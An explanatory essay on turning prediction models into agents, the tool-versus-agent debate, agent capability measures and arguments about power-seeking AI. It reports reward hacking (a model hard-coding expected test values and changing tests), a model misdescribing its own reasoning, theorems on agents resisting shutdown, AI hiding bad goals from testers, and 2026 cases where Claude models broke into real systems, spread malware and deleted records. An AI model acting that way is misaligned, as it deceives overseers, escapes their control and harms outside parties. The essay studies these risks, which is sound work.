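Networks don't always learn the method a programmer would have chosen, even when a task has a simple, exact one. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic in language models. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary, the models used collections of rules of thumb where a general algorithm would have worked.

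Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the total is near 92. Another looks up the last digits in a memorised table, where 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which isn't what they had seen inside it.

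This is good evidence that a network can give the right answers without having learned the textbook algorithm. It doesn't weaken the Sokoban results, because those come from studying the network's mechanism directly rather than from how well it plays.

Rules of thumb can also be surprisingly general. The feature that handles 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in references to scientific papers, where it had to work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number. The Sokoban network, by contrast, has a real search procedure but can use it only for pushing boxes, so a network can have either search or generality without the other.

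None of these experiments found a single search procedure that a network uses across unrelated domains. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing an article and for finishing a couplet, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. They suspect that a model learns to plan for a particular task only after it runs out of easier ways to lower its loss. A model can write out options and compare them on almost any subject, but much of that search takes place in the text it produces, over many passes through the network.

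### A goal of the network's own

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that searches well for the wrong thing. In their example, developers train a network to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red objects would earn the same reward. If the developers then paint the doors blue and leave other red objects in the mazes, the second network will still navigate well, but to a red object instead of the door.

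Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a real mesa-optimiser, with its own planning process and its own way of valuing routes. They distinguish it from an earlier candidate described in 2023 by von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that some language-model networks internally carry out linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. Linear regression is also optimisation, but it doesn't involve acting in an environment.

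The values in the Sokoban network differ from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move, so shorter routes earned more, but the numbers in the path channels don't measure route length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because it builds paths at a limited speed and the shorter path connects to its target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

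Their claim is reasonable by the 2019 definition, since the network builds plans, compares them and acts on the one it scores highest. But its objective is still to get boxes onto targets, which is what training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference between its scoring and the reward benign. The experiment shows that training can produce such a mismatch, but it doesn't show a network using its planning ability to pursue a substantially different aim.

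The chess results show the risk of inferring such an aim from bad behaviour. Leela's network reliably chose safe moves where its training objective would have favoured a sacrifice. Its look-ahead had found the winning line, but a learned habit overrode it. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the network was pursuing safety. Similarly, a network that heads for red objects might be searching for them or just following a rule to turn towards anything red.

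To show that a network has a goal of its own, researchers would need to find a search inside it, identify what that search uses to score its options, and show that the network follows this score when it conflicts with the training objective. Sokoban makes this possible because the reward is one short rule and the plans are visible on a grid. A general language model has learned from human text and many kinds of reward, so it is much harder even to say what its training objective would favour in a new situation. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether today's AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

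## How prediction systems are turned into agents

A developer can build an agent from a language model without knowing whether the network has a goal of its own or whether it plans before it writes. Much of the work consists of giving the network different text to continue and connecting its output to other software. Only some of the steps change the network's parameters.

### From a suggested fix to a deployed one

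Suppose an online shop receives a bug report that the basket page crashes when the basket is empty. To show the average price of the items, the page divides the total price by the number of items, so it divides by zero when there are none.

A network trained only to predict text isn't much help here. Given the report, it produces whatever would probably come next on a web page, which could be a fix, a second bug report, or a comment from someone with the same problem. Its parameters contain a lot of information about how programmers deal with division by zero, but it hasn't been trained to use that information to answer the report.

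Developers then train the model to follow instructions. People write examples of requests with good answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. Developers often also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the parameters to favour the kind people prefer. The model now replies to the bug report by suggesting a check for an empty basket before dividing. An engineer reads the suggestion, pastes it into the code and tests it. The model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person carries out its suggestion.

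A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. It might consider hiding the error message, then reject this because it would hide other faults too. It might consider showing an average of zero, reject that as misleading, and decide to leave the average off the page. The model is searching through options in text, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network, so it can make longer plans than it could in a single pass. Its parameters don't change while it writes, though developers usually train it beforehand to reason well. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) reports a gain of more than 35% on a set of abstract puzzles when a model's reasoning effort went from none to high. Reasoning made little difference on a well-known test of factual knowledge, perhaps because the training data contained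 similar questions.

So far the system has only produced text. To let it act, a programmer puts the model in a loop, using a program called a *harness*:

1. The harness gives the model the bug report, a list of permitted commands, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that runs the shop's tests.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the record.
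4. The harness returns to the first step, unless the model has written that the job is finished.

Running the loop doesn't change the model's parameters, although developers may train a model to use it well. In April 2025, OpenAI released models that it had trained to reason about when and how to use tools. In the shop's case, the model finds the faulty line, edits it and runs the tests. One test fails because the emailed receipt uses the same calculation, so the model fixes the receipt as well. The bug report didn't mention the receipt, and the system found that problem by running the tests, which it could not have done by predicting text alone.

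Long jobs also need memory. Schneider notes that ChatGPT 3.5 could handle only about 4,000 words of input. Newer models can handle millions of tokens (words and word fragments), but harnesses still shorten old results and save notes. After this repair, the agent might save a note that the basket page and the receipt share a calculation. If a related bug appears a month later, the harness adds the note to the model's input, and the agent checks the receipt first. The agent has learned something without any change to its parameters. According to Schneider, lifelong learning in agents mostly works this way, because continually changing the parameters tends to make a network unstable.

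The repair is only on a test copy of the website. To deploy it, the agent needs access to the live site, and the shop's owner has to decide whether the agent may deploy changes without asking first. That decision largely determines how much harm a mistake could do, even though it doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Rewarding success

It's hard to write down the ideal sequence of two hundred commands for fixing a difficult software bug. It's often much easier to check whether a fix worked, and reinforcement learning requires only that check. Developers collect thousands of old bugs, have the model try to fix each one several times, and reward the attempts that pass the tests. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the choices in those attempts more likely.

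A model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show the calculation. Before submitting a fix, it either runs the tests, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or skips them. At θ = 0 the probability is one half, and it rises with θ. Suppose that 80% of fixes succeed when the model tests first and 40% succeed when it doesn't, and that each success earns a reward of 1. The simplest method, called REINFORCE, raises θ after a rewarded attempt with testing and lowers it after a rewarded attempt without testing. Over many attempts, the average change in θ is

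step size × p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4)

With a step size of 4, the first three updates are:

| Updates so far | θ | Chance of testing first | Fixes that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 69% | 67% |
| 3 | 1.13 | 76% | 70% |

The model learns to test its work, even though the developers rewarded only working fixes. A frontier model learns the same way, though it has far more parameters and makes thousands of choices in each attempt. Because a single reward covers the whole attempt, it strengthens useless steps along with useful ones, so training needs many attempts to separate them.

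The reward also doesn't depend on how the model succeeded. If a test checks that the average price in one basket is £12, the model can pass by always returning 12 for that basket without fixing anything. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes the model occasionally returning the values the tests required and sometimes changing the tests themselves.

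Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to strengthen. A network with random parameters would practically never write a working fix, so its rewards would almost all be zero. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Training the network on text first solves this problem. If the resulting model can already repair five bugs in a hundred, reinforcement learning can strengthen the behavior that produced those repairs. Developers normally do the reinforcement learning before release, so the agent that repairs the shop's website receives no reward for doing so.

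### The cost of a human check

Gwern argues that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are worth more to them. A driver, for example, would rather be driven to a destination than be given good directions.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It implies that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Suppose the shop needs 20 minutes to repair and deploy a fix, with 10 minutes for the software and 10 for an engineer's check:

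| Speed of the software | Time with the check | Time without it | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 101 times |

If an engineer takes up half the time a process requires, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. The benefit of removing the engineer therefore grows as the software improves. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a firm would be at a crippling disadvantage if a human overseer took up half the time for each decision.

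Human review of a program's choices may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick.

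The table leaves out the cost of errors. Suppose the engineer's ten minutes cost $20, an outage costs $5,000, and the check catches every fix that would take the website down. If one fix in 100 would cause an outage, the check saves $50 on average and is worth keeping. At one in 1,000, it saves only $5, which is less than it costs. The shop might sensibly let an agent correct spelling mistakes without approval but still require approval for changes to the payment system.

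Liability changes this calculation by making failures more expensive for the owner. A legal requirement for human approval overrides it, however fast the software becomes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist. Schneider writes that laws requiring human oversight already limit the autonomy of AI systems. But these laws may not preserve much real oversight if approval becomes a formality. Gwern sees signs of this in the American military's drone programme, where there are too few human pilots and operational pressure seems to be leading them to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

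The argument is convincing about the direction of the pressure. The strength of that pressure varies a lot between markets, because a ten-minute delay would ruin a trading firm but hardly matters to someone returning a pair of shoes.

### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at answering questions, which is what tools are for. He reasons that a system can learn far more efficiently if it chooses what to look at next.

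Suppose the shop's programmers have made 1,024 changes since the basket page last worked, and one of them introduced the crash. Testing the version after any change shows whether the crash had appeared by then. A system that must choose all its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding the faulty change. If it can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it can start in the middle, halve the remaining candidates each time, and finish in 10 tests. Gwern cites a similar result for a toy problem in learning from labelled examples, where letting the system choose its examples reduces the number it needs for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

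He finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict human moves, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in the human games. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if high-quality training data runs out, AI systems could generate more by interacting with simulations and the real world.

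But many of these choices don't affect anything outside a computer. A chatbot gives some words in its input more weight than others, but that doesn't make it an agent in the sense that worries people. AlphaGo played its practice games on DeepMind's machines, and the finished program could recommend moves to a person. A developer can therefore get much of this benefit by letting a system act during training or on an isolated machine, then using the result as a tool. The model behind OpenAI's October batch of mathematics mostly needed one prompt per problem, so even exceptional results don't always require a system that acts in the outside world. Gwern's argument applies better to questions that can be answered only by testing something in the outside world, such as how customers will react to a new price.

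Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to report, so every strategy available to a tool is also available to an agent. The agent's best strategy therefore scores at least as high as the tool's.

This is correct for the best strategy in each set, but a learning system has to discover its strategy. Gwern therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough future to repay the cost of trying. To see why this matters, suppose that reporting earns 1 point per task, and that an agent needs 10 attempts at acting to find out how much acting earns:

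| Number of tasks | Tool's score | Agent's score if acting earns 0 | Agent's score if acting earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 | 20,000 |

When acting is useless, the agent never quite catches up, but after 10,000 tasks the difference is tiny. That is not reassuring if a single attempt can do lasting damage, because an agent that deletes all the shop's orders while learning may not be given the remaining tasks.

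The proof also assumes that a higher score is a better result. But allowing more actions adds more ways to raise the score, including changing the tests, and the owner may not want some of them. In practice, an agent also competes against a tool and its user, who can carry out the tool's recommendations. Together they can do many of the same things as the agent, but more slowly, so the outcome depends largely on the cost of the human, as in the economic argument.

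The computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to Gwern by distinguishing intelligence from agency. He accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't think a human must always be in the loop. But he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, because nobody could run trillions of training steps by having the model act and wait for a reward. In his account of models like GPT-4, the predictor took 99.9% of the computing, and a small amount of extra training and instructions turned it into a chatbot or an agent.

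This was a reasonable description of GPT-4, and it weakens Gwern's claim that greater agency makes a system intelligent. Most of the shop agent's knowledge of code came from text people had written. However, the 99.9% figure is probably out of date. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that reinforcement learning would take up a sizable fraction of computing spending in 2026 or 2027. Barak's point also offers little reassurance about safety, because if the extra layer is thin, anyone with a strong predictor can cheaply turn it into an agent.

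### Whether training for success produces drive

Gwern's economic argument is about what people will choose to build. On If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers can't keep AI systems docile just by wishing it, because AIs trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven". Longer tasks require more initiative, so training a system to complete them should make it behave more like an agent.

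Reinforcement learning is a plausible way to turn a prediction system into an agent. Suppose the test server fails while a model is fixing a bug. The model earns no reward if it stops and reports the failure, but it can still succeed if it restarts the server or finds another way to run the tests, so training strengthens the second response. After thousands of tasks with different obstacles, the model may have a general habit of working around whatever stops it, even though the developers never intended to reward persistence.

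This is a good reason to expect a model to persist within a task, but a much weaker reason to expect it to pursue the same aim across tasks or to have any aim after a task ends. Developers can also reward a model for stopping to ask permission. That should help in situations similar to those in training, but developers can't be sure the habit will carry over to obstacles they never thought of.

### How much agents do on their own

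Schneider describes five levels of autonomy. Classical machine learning is at level 0, and a chatbot that follows direct instructions is at level 1. Level 2 systems complete multi-step tasks under human supervision, level 3 systems need only occasional guidance, and level 4 systems make decisions independently. One difficulty is that such a scale combines what a system can do with what its owner allows. The shop's agent, for example, might be able to deploy a repair but still have to wait for permission.

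OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can start tasks without being asked but need the user's approval for some actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December, after making them cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices the lower price without being asked to watch for it, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It therefore takes more initiative than Google Maps. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature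 also need the user's approval.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability separately from permission. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. An agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR hires professionals to time most of its tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, with t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is

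P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026, which are task lengths of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. These imply that b is 2/3. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a task length of 44 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately, so the 44 seconds could be badly wrong. But the calculation illustrates why an owner might let an agent do a day's worth of work on a test copy and still want a person to check the result before it goes live.

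METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is faster than many forecasts. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, she already considered her forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

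The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

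Agents succeed considerably less often at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 85% of such tasks if the curve above applied to them. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while research inside a company often depends on context that nobody has written down. Success also depends on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

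Other comparisons also find a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed internally at 80% success, and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. Given these results, a one-week horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model can replace a worker for a week. The results are still consistent with the rapid growth, since OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

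AI models seem particularly weak at judgement on METR's newer tasks. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this pattern, because a program can check in seconds whether a repair passes its tests, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

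### Scoring the 2012 forecasts

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* drew differing answers in 2023. One commentator thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but was hardly agentic at all. Another thought development was clearly heading towards agents. He said he would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions or learn as they went. A third credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in chatbots but thought Gwern was winning, since companies were already trying to turn chatbots into agents.

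Three years later, Gwern's forecast looks the best of these. The most general systems can now take long series of actions without a human, and companies sell them to consumers. They still fall short on learning as they go. Some purchases and other important actions also still need human approval, which we would not expect from the economic argument alone.

Karnofsky's description fitted the early chatbots, but he was wrong to expect tools to remain the norm. Tallinn doubted that the first general AI would be a tool that never helped to create another kind of AI. If the early chatbots count as general AI, events have supported his doubt, because developers built agents from the same kind of model and now use those agents to develop new systems. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", while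 people still set research priorities and decided which systems to deploy.

The Singularity Institute correctly expected developers to build agents, but its successor, MIRI, described them in a way that doesn't fit current systems very well. In 2017 Soares used the task of filling a cauldron to explain how hard it would be to give a machine even a simple goal. A machine that maximised the probability of a full cauldron might flood the room. One reply to the 2023 question pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets such requests sensibly. It learned what people mean by them from human text, and agents built on similar models start with the same understanding. Reinforcement learning then rewards these agents for completing the task, and it preserves that understanding only to the extent that the rewards depend on it or the developers protect it in some other way.

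## The argument from general planning to existential risk

An agent that misinterprets a request does limited damage as long as its owner can switch it off. The argument for existential risk is about agents that would act to prevent this. In outline:

1. Developers build a system that plans across many domains, using a model of the world that includes the system itself and the people overseeing it.
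2. The system pursues outcomes that take a long time to bring about.
3. Resources help with almost any such outcome, and so does staying in operation.
4. The outcomes it pursues differ from the ones its makers intended.
5. The system, perhaps together with others like it, is capable enough to prevail over people who try to stop it.

If all five are true, people could permanently lose control of the future, which could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died.

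### Carlsmith's version

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful versions of the argument. He compares it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to contain, but it isn't *trying* to spread, while a planner with the wrong objective might work against the people containing it. His argument applies to systems that meet three conditions:

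- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

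AlphaGo plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only a Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. But a system that only answers questions can meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, so his test differs from Karnofsky's, which was whether the program carries out its plan or just reports it.

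The conditions don't require a system to be better than humans at everything, to have one fixed goal, or to plan all the time. Carlsmith then estimates the probability of each step in the argument by 2070, assuming that the steps above it are true:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
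| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. These are personal judgements, and he says they should be "held very lightly". With his low and high estimates for each step, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% partly with his mood.

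Events since then have reduced the uncertainty in the top two rows. Companies compete to sell agents, and the best models do research-level mathematics. Setting both rows to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what goals such systems would have and whether people could contain them.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough: the science of building powerful AI proves too hard, governments ban dangerous research, powerful systems have goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable systems with dangerous goals. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence.

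That conclusion depends on whether the four tend to fail together. If each has a 70% chance of working regardless of the others, the chance that all four fail is only 0.8%. But a sudden jump in AI abilities would leave less time both to pass a ban and to develop good oversight, so if one fails, the other could be more likely to fail too.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system can have a reason to stay in operation without having a survival instinct. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist unless its designers take precautions. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play. Omohundro expected advanced systems, across many different goals, to protect themselves, gather resources,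 improve their own abilities and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they would be present unless designers counteracted them.

This is the standard reply to Andreessen's point that AI has no evolved will to live. Staying in operation would be an *instrumental goal*, something the system pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example of how it works, an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can choose B, C or D. It stays forever in whichever state it chooses.

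If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so A is best with probability 1/4 and the right door is best with probability 3/4. If A stands for being switched off and the other states for things the agent could do while running, the agent does best by staying on under three-quarters of randomly drawn goals. With 99 states behind the right door, the share rises to 99%.

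Turner and colleagues define a position's *power* as roughly the average reward an ideal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the position behind the left door has a power of 1/2. The position behind the right door has a power of 3/4 because the agent can pick the best of three rewards there.

The general theorem applies to any list of rewards, independent or not, and covers all the ways of shuffling them among the states. With four different rewards there are 24 shuffles, and the highest reward is behind the right door in 18 of them. Something similar holds in much larger environments, provided that one choice leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, and more.

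The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and always acts optimally. The main results about avoiding shutdown apply to agents that care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

The most doubtful assumption for trained systems is that every shuffle counts equally. Developers don't draw goals from a hat. Suppose that rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training reliably adds 0.5 to the value of A:

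| Bonus for A | Right door best, 3 states behind it | Right door best, 99 states behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A strong enough preference for accepting shutdown outweighs any number of extra options. But nobody knows where a large network would store this preference, so developers can't add it by editing one number. They have to train it in and hope it holds in situations that training didn't cover.

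The theorem therefore explains why power would be useful for many goals, but it doesn't give a probability that a particular trained system will pursue power. A system that seeks more options might also get them harmlessly, for example by requesting them.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

In a 2023 post on LessWrong, Nate Soares argued that the ability to complete long tasks goes along with "wanting" things, in a purely behavioural sense. A system that finishes a long project must detect each obstacle and steer back towards its target, and Soares would call that wanting the target. An attempt to stop the system is another obstacle it would have to overcome to reach that target.

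Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that AI systems were already getting better at long tasks. He thought that if they still didn't appear to want things, this should count as evidence against the theory. Soares had said that chatbots' lack of wants was unsurprising because they couldn't yet do long tasks. That defence is weaker now that agents can finish a week's work.

The strength of Soares's argument also depends on how far a system's wants extend. As with the online shop's repair agent, persistence during a task doesn't give a system a reason to protect itself afterwards, and developers can also train it to stop when its owner tells it to. Soares would expect this exception to be fragile, because persistence helps in almost every other situation. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence both for and against this.

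In an older argument, some people tried to derive goals from rationality itself. Suppose that an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. Someone can repeat this cycle of swaps forever, taking three pennies each time. *Coherence theorems* show that an agent that avoids certain losses of this kind behaves as though it maximises the average value of some score, called a utility function. They concluded that a sufficiently capable AI would have to pursue goals.

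Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the theorems can't show that a capable system will pursue outcomes in the world, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises its utility perfectly if the utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other possible history.

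Shah's objection succeeds against the claim that intelligence alone implies dangerous goals. Reaching that conclusion also requires assuming that the system's utility depends on fairly simple facts about the world and not on its own exact movements. Evidence for this assumption has to come from how people train systems and what they use them for, and developers do deliberately train agents to bring about outcomes. Carlsmith avoids the problem because his argument doesn't rely on utility functions and only requires agents to act enough like planners that people can predict their behavior by treating them as planners.

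### Whether the goals would be the wrong ones

Developers select a network by its measurable behaviour and don't directly control its objectives. As in the maze with red doors, training can reward two different aims equally. Carlsmith still gives only a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build. He thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects tests to reveal many problems before release unless the system hides them. He considers hiding them a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would need to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from deployment to make pretending worthwhile, and avoid detection by people looking for exactly this.

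In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly aim at what their developers intend. He was still very worried about later models. These views are compatible, because success in training a model that can't hide a bad objective or benefit from having one doesn't show whether the same training would work on a model that can.

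A small difference in goals may also be harmless. An agent that writes longer reports than its owner wanted has a slightly wrong goal, but the difference is too small to fight over. The argument requires a system whose goals conflict with human control strongly enough, and for long enough, to make resistance worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues expect such conflicts because resources are scarce and people plan to control AI systems. That is plausible for systems with ambitious goals of their own, but it doesn't show that training will produce such systems.

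### Whether ability brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People dominate other species through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge as well as their brains. They conclude that society can let AI become more capable while limiting what it may do, through measures such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

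They also expect bad systems to fail early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They think companies have good commercial reasons to demand a record of reliability before giving a system more control.

Carlsmith agrees that getting power is much harder than seeking it. A system might need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and many ways of obtaining these would attract attention. It would face defenders with their own AI. It could outperform any single person and still be less capable than a government or a large company. He also thinks a series of alarming failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements.

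He doubts that this will be enough, mostly because of how people might develop these systems. Careful developers may lose business to reckless ones, and rapid progress would leave little time to learn from failures. Systems that understand their situation could also behave well while they are weak, so a good record wouldn't show what they would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. The disagreement is partly about how well the methods for doing so will work when they matter most.

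Their proposal is sound as a policy, and much of it works for systems that are already dangerous, but it is weaker as a prediction. The shop owner saves money by removing the human check, so there is commercial pressure to give agents more access as well as to test them. Permissions can also fail by accident.

Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. In his view, the idea that models will work out the rest by improving themselves is a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He expects reckless companies to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

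Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power. Newport is right that nobody has shown how to build a machine far beyond humans in everything, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that systems of roughly human intelligence could be dangerous. Newport doesn't identify which discoveries are missing, and his confidence that there are "many, many" of them is hard to reconcile with how quickly language models have moved from failing at sums to solving famous problems. His doubts about self-improvement have more support, since people still set the direction of research at the companies that use AI most heavily.

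### What happened during tests in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, as is normal in these tests.

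The company studied three of the cases in depth. It mainly read the record of each model's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way. It also reran the models from some point in the incident with altered evidence to check whether they acted differently.

| Model | What it did | What happened with different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous |
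| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, taking data and deleting records | It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts after concluding that it was on a copy of the internet | It stopped once it concluded the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued |

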